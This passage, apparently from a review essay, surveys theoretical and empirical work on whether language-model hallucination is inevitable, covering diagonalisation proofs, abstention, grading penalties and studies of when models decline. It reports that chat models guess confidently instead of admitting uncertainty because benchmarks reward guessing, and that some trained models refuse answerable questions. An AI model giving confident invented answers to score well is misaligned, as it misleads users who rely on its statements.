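This algorithm also needs a way to tell whether several languages have infinitely many strings in common. Charikar and Pabbaraju prove that checking whether individual strings belong to a language isn't enough for such a guarantee, even with only two candidates. The learner should name a string from their overlap if the overlap is infinite, and otherwise wait until the examples rule one candidate out. If it doesn't know whether the overlap is infinite, it may search forever for a common string or name a false one.

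The basic model also places no limit on memory, so the learner can use every example it has seen. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) studies learners with limited memory, and reports that Flammarion and colleagues have independently studied how the amount of memory a learner uses affects how much of the target it learns.

A chat model has to answer the question it is given, so it can't choose a safe subject. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their theorem to prompts by letting an adversary supply the beginning of each string. The learner still succeeds in the limit if every candidate language contains arbitrarily long continuations of every prompt. But even with two candidates, no fixed number of examples guarantees success. In their example, both languages contain all strings that begin with "a". One also contains the strings of odd length that begin with "b",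 and the other contains those of even length. If the learner has seen only strings that begin with "a", however many, it can only guess how to continue the prompt "b".

They also consider a weaker condition, which only requires the adversary to ensure that each prompt has at least one new valid continuation. A learner can sometimes infer the answer from this guarantee. Suppose it has seen −1, −2 and −3, and the adversary asks for another negative number. The target must then contain a number below −3, so −4 is certainly valid. A user's question, such as one about the 15 Elves of San Salami, comes with no guarantee that a valid answer exists.

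## Do the limits of computation make hallucination inevitable?

A generator that chooses its own subject can keep to safe statements. Xu and colleagues instead consider a model that has to respond to every possible prompt. They treat the model as a computable function, meaning that a program can work out its response to any prompt and always finishes. They represent the truth as another computable function, f, which allows only one right response to each prompt, so even a correct answer in different words counts as a hallucination.

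They prove by diagonalisation that every such model fails for some possible set of correct answers. Georg Cantor devised this method in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

### The diagonal argument

Suppose three models each answer yes or no to the same three prompts. Reversing the bold responses on the table's diagonal gives a set of correct answers that each model gets wrong at least once.

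| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Truth | no | no | yes |

Each model is wrong about the prompt that shares its number, so model 1 is wrong about prompt 1 and model 2 about prompt 2. The same rule works for an endless list of models and prompts. If a program can produce the list of models, another program can compute the right responses. For prompt 50, it runs model 50 on that prompt and returns something else.

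More training doesn't help, because the list has a separate row for each stage of each model's training. The truth also determines the training examples, but this isn't circular if the examples follow the order of the prompts. In the ordering that Xu and colleagues use, a model that has seen j examples never appears before row j + 1, so the construction has already fixed the answers to all j training prompts when it reaches that model's row.

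Their first theorem states that if a program can list a set of models, some computable truth makes every model in the set hallucinate on at least one prompt, at every stage of training. The second extends this to infinitely many prompts. The truth now differs from the responses of each of the first n models on prompt n. Model 1 is therefore wrong on every prompt, model 2 on every prompt from the second onwards, and so on. This needs more than two possible responses. In the table, models 1 and 2 respond no and yes to prompt 2, so the right response would have to be a third one, such as "maybe".

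Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, try to prove the second theorem with only two responses by contradicting one model on each prompt. For prompt k, their rule picks the model whose number is the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. This remainder is always k, so the rule contradicts each model only once. Going through the models in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and so on would repair the proof.

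The third theorem applies the second to a list that contains a single model, so it covers any computable model. Xu and colleagues conclude that no model can eliminate its own hallucinations by checking its work or reasoning step by step, because a model that uses these methods is still a program.

### A truth designed to defeat the model

The proof doesn't depend on language, training text or neural networks. It also applies to a chess program or a spreadsheet, as long as the program always responds. The correct answers that a model fails to give can also be easy for another program to compute, since it only has to run the model and return a different response.

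Xu and colleagues argue that real models must hallucinate because the formal world they define is part of the real one. This conclusion needs a further premise, because their third theorem shows only that each model fails under some truth. People use a model in one world, and the facts of that world need not be the ones under which it fails. The conclusion follows if the model must handle every computable truth, which is what Xu and colleagues mean by a general problem solver.

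A truth defined by contradicting a model's guesses can resemble ordinary facts. Xu and colleagues also prove that every computable model gets some computable ordering wrong, and they mention rankings of films as an example. One can construct such a ranking by taking films two at a time and putting each pair in the opposite order from the model's guess. The earlier pairs give no hint about the next one, much as other people's birthdays give no hint about a stranger's. But the model is always wrong here only because the ranking depends on its guesses. If a coin toss decided each pair, the model would be right about half the time.

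The learner's prior knowledge also matters. Suppose it knows that some program computes the truth within a fixed time limit, such as n³ steps for a prompt of n characters. A program can list all candidates that meet this limit, so the learner can choose the first one that fits every example so far. If every prompt eventually appears among the examples, the learner settles on a correct candidate and makes no more errors. No program can list all computable truths in this way, because the same method could then learn every one of them, which the third theorem rules out.

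Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, accepts that the theorems are formally valid but raises three objections to them. First, he does not regard every error as a hallucination, least of all in a world constructed to contradict the model. Second, he objects that the theorems allow only one right response, since a sentence can be rephrased and "I don't know" is not simply a wrong answer. Third, real prompts have a maximum length, so there are finitely many and a large enough training set could include them all. This is true, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

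Some limits of computation apply even when the correct answers aren't chosen to defeat a particular model. Xu and colleagues point out that existing language models run in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the prompt's length. So these models can't list every string of n letters that uses only a and b, because the number of strings doubles with each extra letter. For n = 40 there are about 1.1 trillion strings, and a program that wrote a hundred a second would need about 350 years. A model could honestly reply that the list is too long, but Xu and colleagues' definition counts that reply as a hallucination too.

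The halting problem asks whether a given program will eventually stop. The correct answers are the same for every model, and Mohsin and colleagues show that any computable model that always answers yes or no must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, adding a table of corrections would produce a program that solves the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

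### Infinitely many errors with a small probability

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, by Suzuki and co-authors, first strengthens the negative result and then limits its importance. It allows each prompt to have several acceptable responses and constructs a single truth under which every computable model gives unacceptable responses to infinitely many prompts. No program can compute this truth, because such a program would itself be a model that makes no errors.

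To prove that hallucination can still be arbitrarily rare, whatever the truth is, the paper uses a learner that simply memorises. It stores every training prompt with its answer, repeats the answer when the prompt comes up again, and returns an empty string for any other prompt. The theorem requires that:

- the training prompts are independent draws from the same distribution as the prompts the model will later receive;
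- every training answer is acceptable;
- there are enough examples.

To see how both theorems can hold, suppose prompt n arrives with probability 1/(n(n + 1)), so the first prompt has probability 1/2, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12. The prompts from the kth onwards then have a combined probability of 1/k. Suppose also that the truth is the one constructed to make every model err. The construction lists all the models and makes model k wrong on every prompt from the kth onwards.

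A memoriser that has stored the right responses to the first million prompts is one of the models on this list, and its place must be later than the millionth. It is wrong about infinitely many prompts, as the negative theorem requires, but these all lie beyond the first million and together make up about one in a million of the prompts it receives. A memoriser with more data is a different program with a later place on the list, so its errors are rarer still, though no single program is ever free of errors.

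The amount of data needed depends on the distribution of prompts, so setting it in advance requires some knowledge of prompt lengths. Suppose prompts use 26 letters and a space, and 99.5% of them have at most ten characters. By the paper's formula, about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ examples guarantee, with 99% probability, a hallucination rate below 1%. This number grows exponentially with prompt length, because the memoriser may need examples of nearly every short string.

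For any learning algorithm and any number of training examples, some set of correct answers and some distribution of prompts make the expected hallucination rate at least one half. One can build such a case by spreading the prompts evenly over twice as many strings as there are examples, so that at least half are missing from the training data, and making the answers to those impossible to infer. This construction ignores the regularities of real language, so the paper presents its theorem as a reply to the diagonal argument rather than as a guide to how much data developers need.

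The memoriser can err only on a prompt it hasn't seen, so its hallucination rate is at most the missing mass of its training prompts. For any fixed source, the missing mass falls to zero as the data grow, though possibly very slowly. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with Kalai and Vempala's bound, which applies to a given amount of data. Suzuki and co-authors set that bound aside as a case in which the training data and the real world have different distributions, but Kalai and Vempala assume that the training documents come from the same source they measure the model against.

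The paper compares these rare errors to those in data compression, where engineers accept codes that fail on a huge number of possible messages because those messages almost never occur. It attributes frequent hallucinations to the data or the algorithm. This is a persuasive reply to the diagonalisation argument, but problems with "the data" then include every fact missing from the training set.

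### The cost of never giving a wrong answer

A system can avoid all errors by always abstaining, but then it is useless. In *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, Imamura (2026) asks how many questions a system can answer without ever being wrong. The system responds Yes, No or Abstain to every question, and only a wrong Yes or No counts as a hallucination.

The answer involves pairs of sets that no program can reliably tell apart. For example, let set A contain every program that prints "yes" when given its own text as input, and let set B contain every program that prints "no" instead. Programs that do anything else, such as running forever, belong to neither.

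Suppose someone has a checker that always correctly answers the question "Is this program in group A?" We can write a program T that passes its input to the checker, then prints "no" if the checker answers "yes" and prints "yes" otherwise. We then ask the checker whether T is in group A.

| Checker's response about T | What T prints on its own text | T's group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | "no" | B | wrong answer |
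| No | "yes" | A | wrong answer |
| Abstain | "yes" | A | no error, but no answer |

The checker has to abstain, even though anyone can find the right answer by running T. Logicians call groups like A and B computably inseparable. A program can list the members of each, but no program that always finishes can answer Yes for every member of A and No for every member of B, however it answers for other inputs.

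Imamura's theorem follows directly. It states that no computable system that always responds and is never wrong can answer every question about both groups. He presents this as a new use of a classical result rather than as new mathematics. His example is a consistent formal theory that includes enough arithmetic for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply. The statements the theory proves and those it refutes are inseparable, so a system that never errs must abstain on some statements the theory settles.

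The requirement to respond in finite time is essential here. A program could search through all possible proofs, respond Yes if it finds a proof of the statement, and respond No if it finds a refutation. It would be right about every statement the theory settles but would search forever on the others. Imamura shows that letting a system run forever in this way does not help with certain harder pairs of sets.

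The theorem doesn't apply to every subject. A table can hold the answers to any finite set of questions, so inseparability gives a model no reason to abstain from questions about birthdays. Some mathematical theories are also decidable, meaning an algorithm can settle every statement in them. One is Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication. However, Xu and colleagues include it among the problems on which existing models fail, because the time needed to settle a statement grows doubly exponentially with its length.

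The theorem also does not measure how much coverage a system loses. A system that never errs must abstain on infinitely many members of A and B, since a table could supply any finite number of missing answers. But those questions may be very rare in practice, and Imamura states that the result does not estimate hallucination rates. How good trained models are at deciding when to abstain is a separate, empirical question.

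### Escaping with an oracle

*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2025) arranges such limits in a hierarchy and claims that retrieval, in which a model consults an outside source, provides an "absolute escape" from them.

The first level of the hierarchy adapts diagonalisation to models that give probabilities. It assigns each model a prompt on which every response is correct except the model's most likely one. If there are M possible responses, the most likely one has a probability of at least 1/M, so the model errs at least that often on that prompt. With a million possible responses, the guaranteed error rate on that prompt is one in a million. If responses can have any length, there are infinitely many and the guarantee disappears.

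The second level is the halting problem. The third is storage, because a model of limited size can't reproduce a random string containing more information than it can hold. This limit is closer to everyday use, and Shi and colleagues give the example of asking a model to recite a particular paragraph of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. But the proof again adds one difficult prompt to the truth, and it doesn't establish how often users would send that prompt. None of the three levels provides a hallucination rate over the prompts a model receives.

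The escape relies on an oracle, which in computability theory is an imaginary device that answers questions a program may be unable to answer. Shi and colleagues define the truth as whatever the oracle returns, and they make the oracle contradict every ordinary model on at least one prompt. A model that copies the oracle's answers never hallucinates, because its output is correct by definition.

A search engine or a database is poorly described as such an oracle, because an oracle that contradicts every computable model can't itself be computable, whereas software that searches a fixed collection of documents is. Real documents can also be wrong or out of date, and a model can misread them. Xu and colleagues claim only that their third theorem doesn't apply when a model receives information about the truth other than through training examples, and they say that how well this works on a large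 scale is an open problem. Even then, a model together with a fixed database is still a program, so there is some other possible truth that the combination would get wrong.

### Karpowicz's impossibility theorem

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, uses economics instead of computability. He pictures the parts of a model, such as its attention heads (components that select which earlier words to draw on), as bidders in an auction that decides the answer. Each has its own knowledge, and its payoff is the value it places on the answer minus a charge. He lists four desirable properties:

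- each component does best by reporting its knowledge truthfully;
- the charges add up to zero, which he calls conservation of information;
- no component with relevant knowledge does better by staying out;
- the answer is the best one that the available knowledge supports.

Karpowicz proves that these properties conflict when the components' knowledge is "contested", which roughly means that all of them hold the same relevant fact. Suppose two components know the same fact, and revealing it adds 1 to the value of the answer. The answer is worth 0 if neither reveals the fact and 1 if either or both do. For the charges to balance, this value has to be the sum of two parts, one depending only on the first component's report and the other only on the second's. The value when both reveal the fact plus the value when neither does would then equal the sum of the two values when only one does, but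 the first total is 1 and the second is 2. If the components instead know different facts worth 1 each, the answer is worth 2 when both reveal them, so the totals match and the conflict disappears.

This proof assumes that the components' knowledge is statistically independent and that their payoffs have this particular form. Karpowicz concedes that independence is usually too strong an assumption for neural networks. He proves separate results for components that report probabilities and for a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In the transformer, the combined answer always receives more confidence than his accounting assigns to the separate contributions. But the size of this excess depends on how one divides the network into components, and that choice doesn't affect the output.

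The theorem therefore gives no hallucination rate and doesn't show that any output is false. Karpowicz himself acknowledges that an answer with excess confidence can still be correct. In one of his examples, a user asks how trade talks ended, but the model's only information is that the talks took place and what one side wanted. The model could give this information and add that it has none about the outcome. Karpowicz considers this reply imperfect because users may find it unsatisfying, but nothing in it is false.

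### The open-world argument

Suzuki and co-authors assume that future prompts will resemble the training data. Bowen Xu rejects this assumption for any system that must work in an open world, where the tasks are not known in advance and the future may differ from the past. His argument draws on David Hume's point that past experience can't guarantee predictions about the future. Bertrand Russell illustrated this with a turkey that is fed at the same time every day and expects this to continue, until the day it is killed.

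He distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. In the first, a model contradicts a fact in its training data, and further training can correct the error. In the second, it generalises wrongly to a case outside the data. He considers this kind inevitable because no finite experience determines the right generalisation. A separate program that detects errors would not solve the problem, since it would also have to generalise to new cases. He classes facts that have changed since training as outdated knowledge, which belongs to neither kind.

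The argument does not show that hallucination is inevitable. A prediction that isn't guaranteed to be right may be wrong, but it doesn't have to be. Someone who expects the sun to rise each morning has no proof that it will, yet may never be mistaken. Showing that errors must occur would also require a premise about how the world will change.

Deriving an error rate requires an even stronger premise. If every possible world were equally likely, any yes/no guess about an unseen case would be wrong half the time, but learning would then be pointless. Bowen Xu doesn't assume this, and he notes that no agent could adapt to a wholly unstable environment. He also doesn't accept abstention as a general solution. A system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2, even though that question is not in its records. If it answered only from memory, it would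 avoid false generalisations but miss the many cases where generalising gives the right answer.

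## Can a model avoid these errors by declining to answer?

Some models make no errors, so any proof that models must err has to exclude them. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues mention a model that always replies "I don't know", one that only repeats an error-free training set, and the calculator with a database of answers.

### What error-free models give up

All three predict text poorly, because each gives some real text a probability of zero, which makes its cross-entropy infinite. A model that matched an error-free source exactly would predict text as well as possible and make no errors, but Kalai and colleagues point out that training it would take a prohibitive amount of data.

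They therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Post-training can teach a model to decline when it doesn't know a fact, but this makes the model less well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues accept this in the *Nature* article, where they write that aligned models should not hallucinate and should therefore be poorly calibrated. The conclusion doesn't apply to every base model, because the paper's formal definition includes the model that repeats its training set. It applies only to base models that predict new text well from incomplete data.

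A model that declines to answer gives up few correct answers when the missing facts are arbitrary. Suppose a fifth of users' questions ask for birthdays absent from the training data. A system that recalls its data perfectly can answer the other four fifths. If it also guessed the missing birthdays, it would get one right for every 364 wrong. Declining gives up more when guesses have a fair chance of being right. If each has a 60% chance, the model loses six correct answers for every four wrong ones it avoids.

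A neural network also has to determine which facts it has stored reliably. In OpenAI's summary for general readers, Kalai and colleagues suggest that this can be easier for a small model. A model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori, but a model that has learned some has to estimate how likely each of its answers is to be right.

### A bound for models that make unseen statements

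Kalai and Vempala's bound on errors subtracts miscalibration, so it is weaker for a poorly calibrated model. But Das and Srivastava show that giving up calibration doesn't help a model avoid errors if it still makes statements absent from its training data. They call the total probability of such statements the model's innovation rate.

Their main theorem uses three quantities:

- K is the largest number of facts that the source could contain.
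- U is the set of possible statements that are absent from the training data, and |U| is the number of them.
- δ is the probability that the bound fails. (In the Is-It-Valid theorem, the same letter stood for a calibration gap.)

For any δ between K/|U| and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ, given the training data:

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δ|U|))

Suppose there are at most 10,000 facts and a billion unseen statements, and unseen statements make up 5% of the model's output. With δ = 0.01, K/(δ|U|) is 10⁴/10⁷, or 0.001. The bound is 0.05 × (1 − 0.001), or 0.04995, so with 99% probability nearly all of that 5% is false.

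The proof assumes, as Kalai and Vempala do, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. On average, true statements then make up at most K/|U| of the model's unseen output, or 1 in 100,000 in the example. Applying Markov's inequality to this average gives the bound.

The inequality doesn't include calibration or the size of the training set, so it can distinguish two models that the Is-It-Valid bound could not. The model that states only the 80 birthdays it has learned has an innovation rate of 0, while the model that also gives a confident date for each of the 20 strangers has a rate of 0.20. There are 7,300 possible statements about the 20 strangers, and 20 of them are true, so by the same proof the second model's hallucination rate is at least 0.145 with 99% probability.

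A second theorem by Das and Srivastava gives a much smaller bound with greater certainty. With probability at least 1 − K/|U|, the hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate divided by K + 1. In the example, there is a 99.999% probability that at least one output in 200,000 is false. If no statement gets more than 1/(K + 1) of the model's unseen output, the true statements, of which there are at most K, make up at most K/(K + 1) of it, and the rest is false. If the model puts more than 1/(K + 1) on a single statement, that statement is almost certainly false.

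Their conclusion that more training data alone cannot eliminate hallucination holds for a fixed innovation rate, but more data might lower that rate. They prove that the rate cannot fall below the missing mass divided by K + 1, minus the miscalibration. With a missing mass of 0.20 and K = 10,000, this lower bound is only 0.00002 for a calibrated model. The bound is so small because a model can count as calibrated even if it gives the same probability to one common unseen fact and thousands of rare facts from its training data.

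### Unseen statements that follow a rule

The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but wrong for arithmetic. Suppose the source can produce any correct sum, and the calculator system writes sums that aren't in its data. Its innovation rate is positive because these sums are new, and its hallucination rate is zero because they are all correct. The theorem doesn't apply here, because "3 + 8 = 11" and "3 + 8 = 12" are not equally likely to be true, even if neither is in the data.

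Like Kalai and Vempala, Das and Srivastava can allow an unseen statement to be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one, which multiplies K/(δ|U|) by r. With the numbers above, the bound disappears once r reaches 1,000, but r must be at least 100,000 to allow for a sum that is certainly correct. The theorem therefore limits models that innovate without evidence but hardly applies to models that reason from what they have learned.

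The theorem also counts anything the source cannot produce as a hallucination. Taken literally, this includes "I don't know Ana's birthday" if the source could not produce that sentence.

Das and Srivastava trained n-gram models on 2,350 short customer reviews to test whether the link between innovation and hallucination holds when the assumptions fail. The innovation rate was the share of generated texts that were not in the training data. To measure the hallucination rate, people and four language models judged whether each text could be a review. The two rates were close for every judge. But the experiment measured whether the text made sense, not whether it was true. An n-gram model mostly creates new text by joining pieces of old reviews, which often produces nonsense. A modern chat model could write a thousand new reviews that all pass as reviews, which would give it an innovation rate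 of 100% and a hallucination rate close to zero on this test.

Das and Srivastava also cite a 2025 result by Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, which uses learning theory, without assuming calibration, to show that hallucination is inevitable. It is one of the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learner can succeed in every possible world from data alone. The usual argument compares two worlds where the training examples are the same but some new statement is true in only one. The learner sees the same data in both, so if it makes the statement, it is wrong in one of them. It can avoid this error by making no new statements, or by starting with a correct assumption about the world, such as that addition works the same way for all numbers.

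### Why trained models still guess

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chat models what "PGGB" stands for, and all three answered incorrectly. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". These models had been through post-training, so theorems about base models do not imply that they had to answer.

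Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess instead of abstaining because of the way developers grade them. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. At least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so abstaining never gives the best expected score, however unsure the model is.

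Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both know 60 answers and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that abstains when unsure scores 60 and makes no errors. The model that always guesses scores about 70 and makes about 30 errors, so it ranks higher on a leaderboard.

Two OpenAI models show the same pattern on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. In the summary for general readers, Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model answered slightly more questions correctly but made almost three times as many errors. If a correct answer earned one point and an error lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4.

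Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users' messages on a ten-point scale. Its rubric gives 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains hallucinations, but only 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help the user, so declining to answer may still score lower than inventing an answer. Several benchmarks also use language models as graders, and these models sometimes mark a long wrong answer as correct.

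This explanation is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues support it mainly by analysing incentives. They concede that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations, but claim that developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by test scores. They did not train models under different grading rules to see whether the rules change how often models guess.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, report an experiment that comes closer to testing this. They trained open models by reinforcement learning with two kinds of reward. One gave a point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention, while the other also penalised errors. They scored both versions with penalties for errors, on a scale where always abstaining earns zero. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, the larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored −0.13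 after training with the first reward and +0.03 after training with the second. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, it scored −0.35 and −0.04 respectively. The second reward had an advantage because the test used the same kind of penalty, but the gap shows that right-or-wrong rewards can produce a model that answers too often.

### Confidence targets

A suitable penalty can remove the incentive to guess. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is a stated confidence target. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

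p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when p is greater than the target t. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, for t = 0.75 it is 3, and for t = 0.9 it is 9. (The preprint gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, a misprint that the *Nature* article corrects.) With t = 0.75, a model that is 60% sure loses 0.6 points on average by answering. With t = 0, there is no penalty, and the rule becomes ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

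Several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalized wrong answers, and researchers have studied such penalties for decades. Kalai and colleagues also suggest that developers state the penalty in the question itself and apply it to the main existing benchmarks, since separate hallucination tests rarely influence leaderboards.

If the penalty for a wrong answer is hidden, a model has to guess how confident it should be before answering. Answering whenever it is more than 50% sure works best if errors lose 1 point, but a lower threshold is better if errors lose nothing, and a higher one is better if they lose 9 points. When the question states the penalty, a single model can do best in all three cases by adjusting its threshold. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural calibration. An auditor can test it by comparing the model's right and wrong answers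 at different penalties, without asking for numerical probabilities.

The three categories of correct, wrong and "I don't know" leave out less specific answers, which can be true and informative when a precise answer would be a guess. For example, a model that can't reliably produce the date of Kalai's birthday, but was trained on text that places it in autumn, could give only the season.

### Testing stated penalties

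In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues call a question with a stated scoring rule an "open rubric". They tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers each question twice, gives the first answer if the two agree, and otherwise abstains. They tried the method on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time.

In the table, the first number in each pair is the model's score without the check and the second is its score with it.

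| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

When the question included no rule, the check reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The check improved every score under open rubrics.

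The improvement in the "told to guess" column doesn't show that checking for agreement raises accuracy. Abstaining is pointless there, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a prompt asking the model to pick the better of its two answers, and the gain comes from that step. Under a hidden penalty of 1, the original check would also have improved scores. It raised GPT-5's, for example, from 0.05 to 0.28.

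Even without the check, stating the penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, so these models could be more cautious when told the penalty. They were still not cautious enough, because with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check and would have done better by never answering.

### The cost of checking and refusing

The agreement check requires two answers and a comparison for each question, so it takes about three times as many model calls. The whole experiment cost $2,779, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to the long reasoning these models do before they answer. A company with millions of users might not want to pay three times as much to replace some wrong answers with refusals.

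Users may also dislike refusals. When Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison of OpenAI's small models, GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions. When instructed to guess, it declined fewer than 2%. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Judging from these totals, it would have correctly answered fewer than one in ten of the questions it had declined, so most of its refusals prevented errors. But someone who can easily check an answer may prefer such a guess to no answer.

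The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on what the answer is for. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym with a wrong elevator capacity limit, which could lead to injury. They acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so open-rubric tests differ from ordinary use. Their experiment doesn't measure how people react to refusals. If customers abandon a chat model that declines too often, its developer will have a commercial reason to make it guess even after the leaderboards change.

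### Training a model to abstain

Even with the right incentives, a model has to learn which answers to withhold. In their main experiment, Terven and colleagues compared two ways of deciding when Qwen3-14B should abstain, without letting it search for information. The first used reinforcement learning to train the model to answer or abstain. The second left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector, a modified copy of it, to predict whether each answer was right. The selector learned from 8,000 of the model's answers to TriviaQA questions. It released an answer only if it estimated that the answer's probability of being right was above the confidence target.

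The table gives averages over two targets, 0.65 and 0.85, which the researchers did not use in reinforcement learning. The second row shows the reinforcement-learning variant with the best average score.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among answers | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the target | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
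| Reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Original model's confidence, recalibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

On TriviaQA, using the selector released more answers than using the model's recalibrated confidence, and fewer of them were wrong. Recalibration changes the model's probabilities but not the ranking of its answers, whereas the selector learned a better ranking.

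The selector did much worse on NQ-Open, which it had not trained on. Every method scored below zero there, so always abstaining would have done better. The selector was also overconfident on these questions. At the 0.85 target, it released only answers it rated more than 85% likely to be right, but about a third of them were marked wrong.

Some of those answers may have been right, because the automatic grader accepted only wordings on a list. One person, with suggestions from ChatGPT, reviewed 150 responses from both tests and found 40 correct answers that the grader had rejected. Correcting these grades barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA and left its average score on NQ-Open slightly below zero.

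Reinforcement learning gave inconclusive results. Terven and colleagues compared four variants, each trained from three random seeds, and which variants did better changed from seed to seed. For example, making the penalty depend on the stated target helped in two runs and hurt in the third.

One difficulty is that this kind of training has the model produce eight responses to a question and favours those that earn more than the others. Suppose all eight are answers and two are correct. At a target of 0.65, a correct answer earns 0.35 and a wrong one −0.65. At 0.85, they earn 0.15 and −0.85. Every reward is 0.20 lower at the higher target, but the differences between them are the same, so the training signal is identical. The model can learn from the penalty for errors only if some of the eight responses are abstentions, and when a model rarely abstains, few sets of eight include one. Terven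 and colleagues note that this doesn't establish why their runs varied so much.

The main comparison used one family of models, and the training budget was small, so the experiments don't rule out teaching abstention through reinforcement learning. They do show that a model can learn to withhold wrong answers on one set of questions and still be overconfident on another.

### What decides between answering and abstaining

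Researchers have also looked for the parts of a network that determine whether it answers or declines. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They asked the models questions, half of which were unanswerable, for example because nobody knows the answer or because the text supplied with the question lacked the necessary information.

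They measured each model's preference for answering over abstaining just before it wrote its first token. They took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". In 97.6% of cases, the model answered when the difference was positive and abstained when it was negative.

When an answerable and an unanswerable question were paired at random, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time, so the models had some information about which questions they couldn't answer. Even so, the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, and for 41% in the worst model.

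To find out which components produce the margin, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and feed-forward layer, the two main types of component in a transformer. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while also pushing all the gates towards open in one run and towards closed in another. The components whose gates resisted this push mattered to the decision, and they made up about 5% of the components in a typical model.

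Components that favoured answering tended to be in earlier layers, and those that favoured abstaining in later ones. On many unanswerable questions, the preference for answering had already grown too strong for the later components to reverse. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a failure of control rather than of knowledge.

They tested this account by changing the strength of the components. When they amplified the abstaining components up to threefold, the models answered fewer unanswerable questions (20%, down from 30%) but declined more answerable ones (42%, up from 32%). Greater amplification did not eliminate the unsupported answers. Amplifying the answering components had the opposite effect, and when those components were at ten times their normal strength, the models almost never declined an answerable question.

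The components contain more information than the models use. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on them to decide whether the model should answer. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the sign of the margin. Most of the gain came from fewer needless refusals, which fell from 32% to 13% of answerable questions. The reported averages imply that the share of unanswerable questions the model answered fell much less, from about 30% to about 25%.

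This study leaves out answerable questions that the model gets wrong, such as a request for a birthday that some people know but the training data lack. Terven and colleagues' selector addresses such questions. It ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one about 85% of the time on TriviaQA and 79% on NQ-Open. A selector this accurate can remove many errors, but a threshold low enough to release most of the correct answers will also release some wrong ones.

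## Which of these results apply to a deployed chat model?

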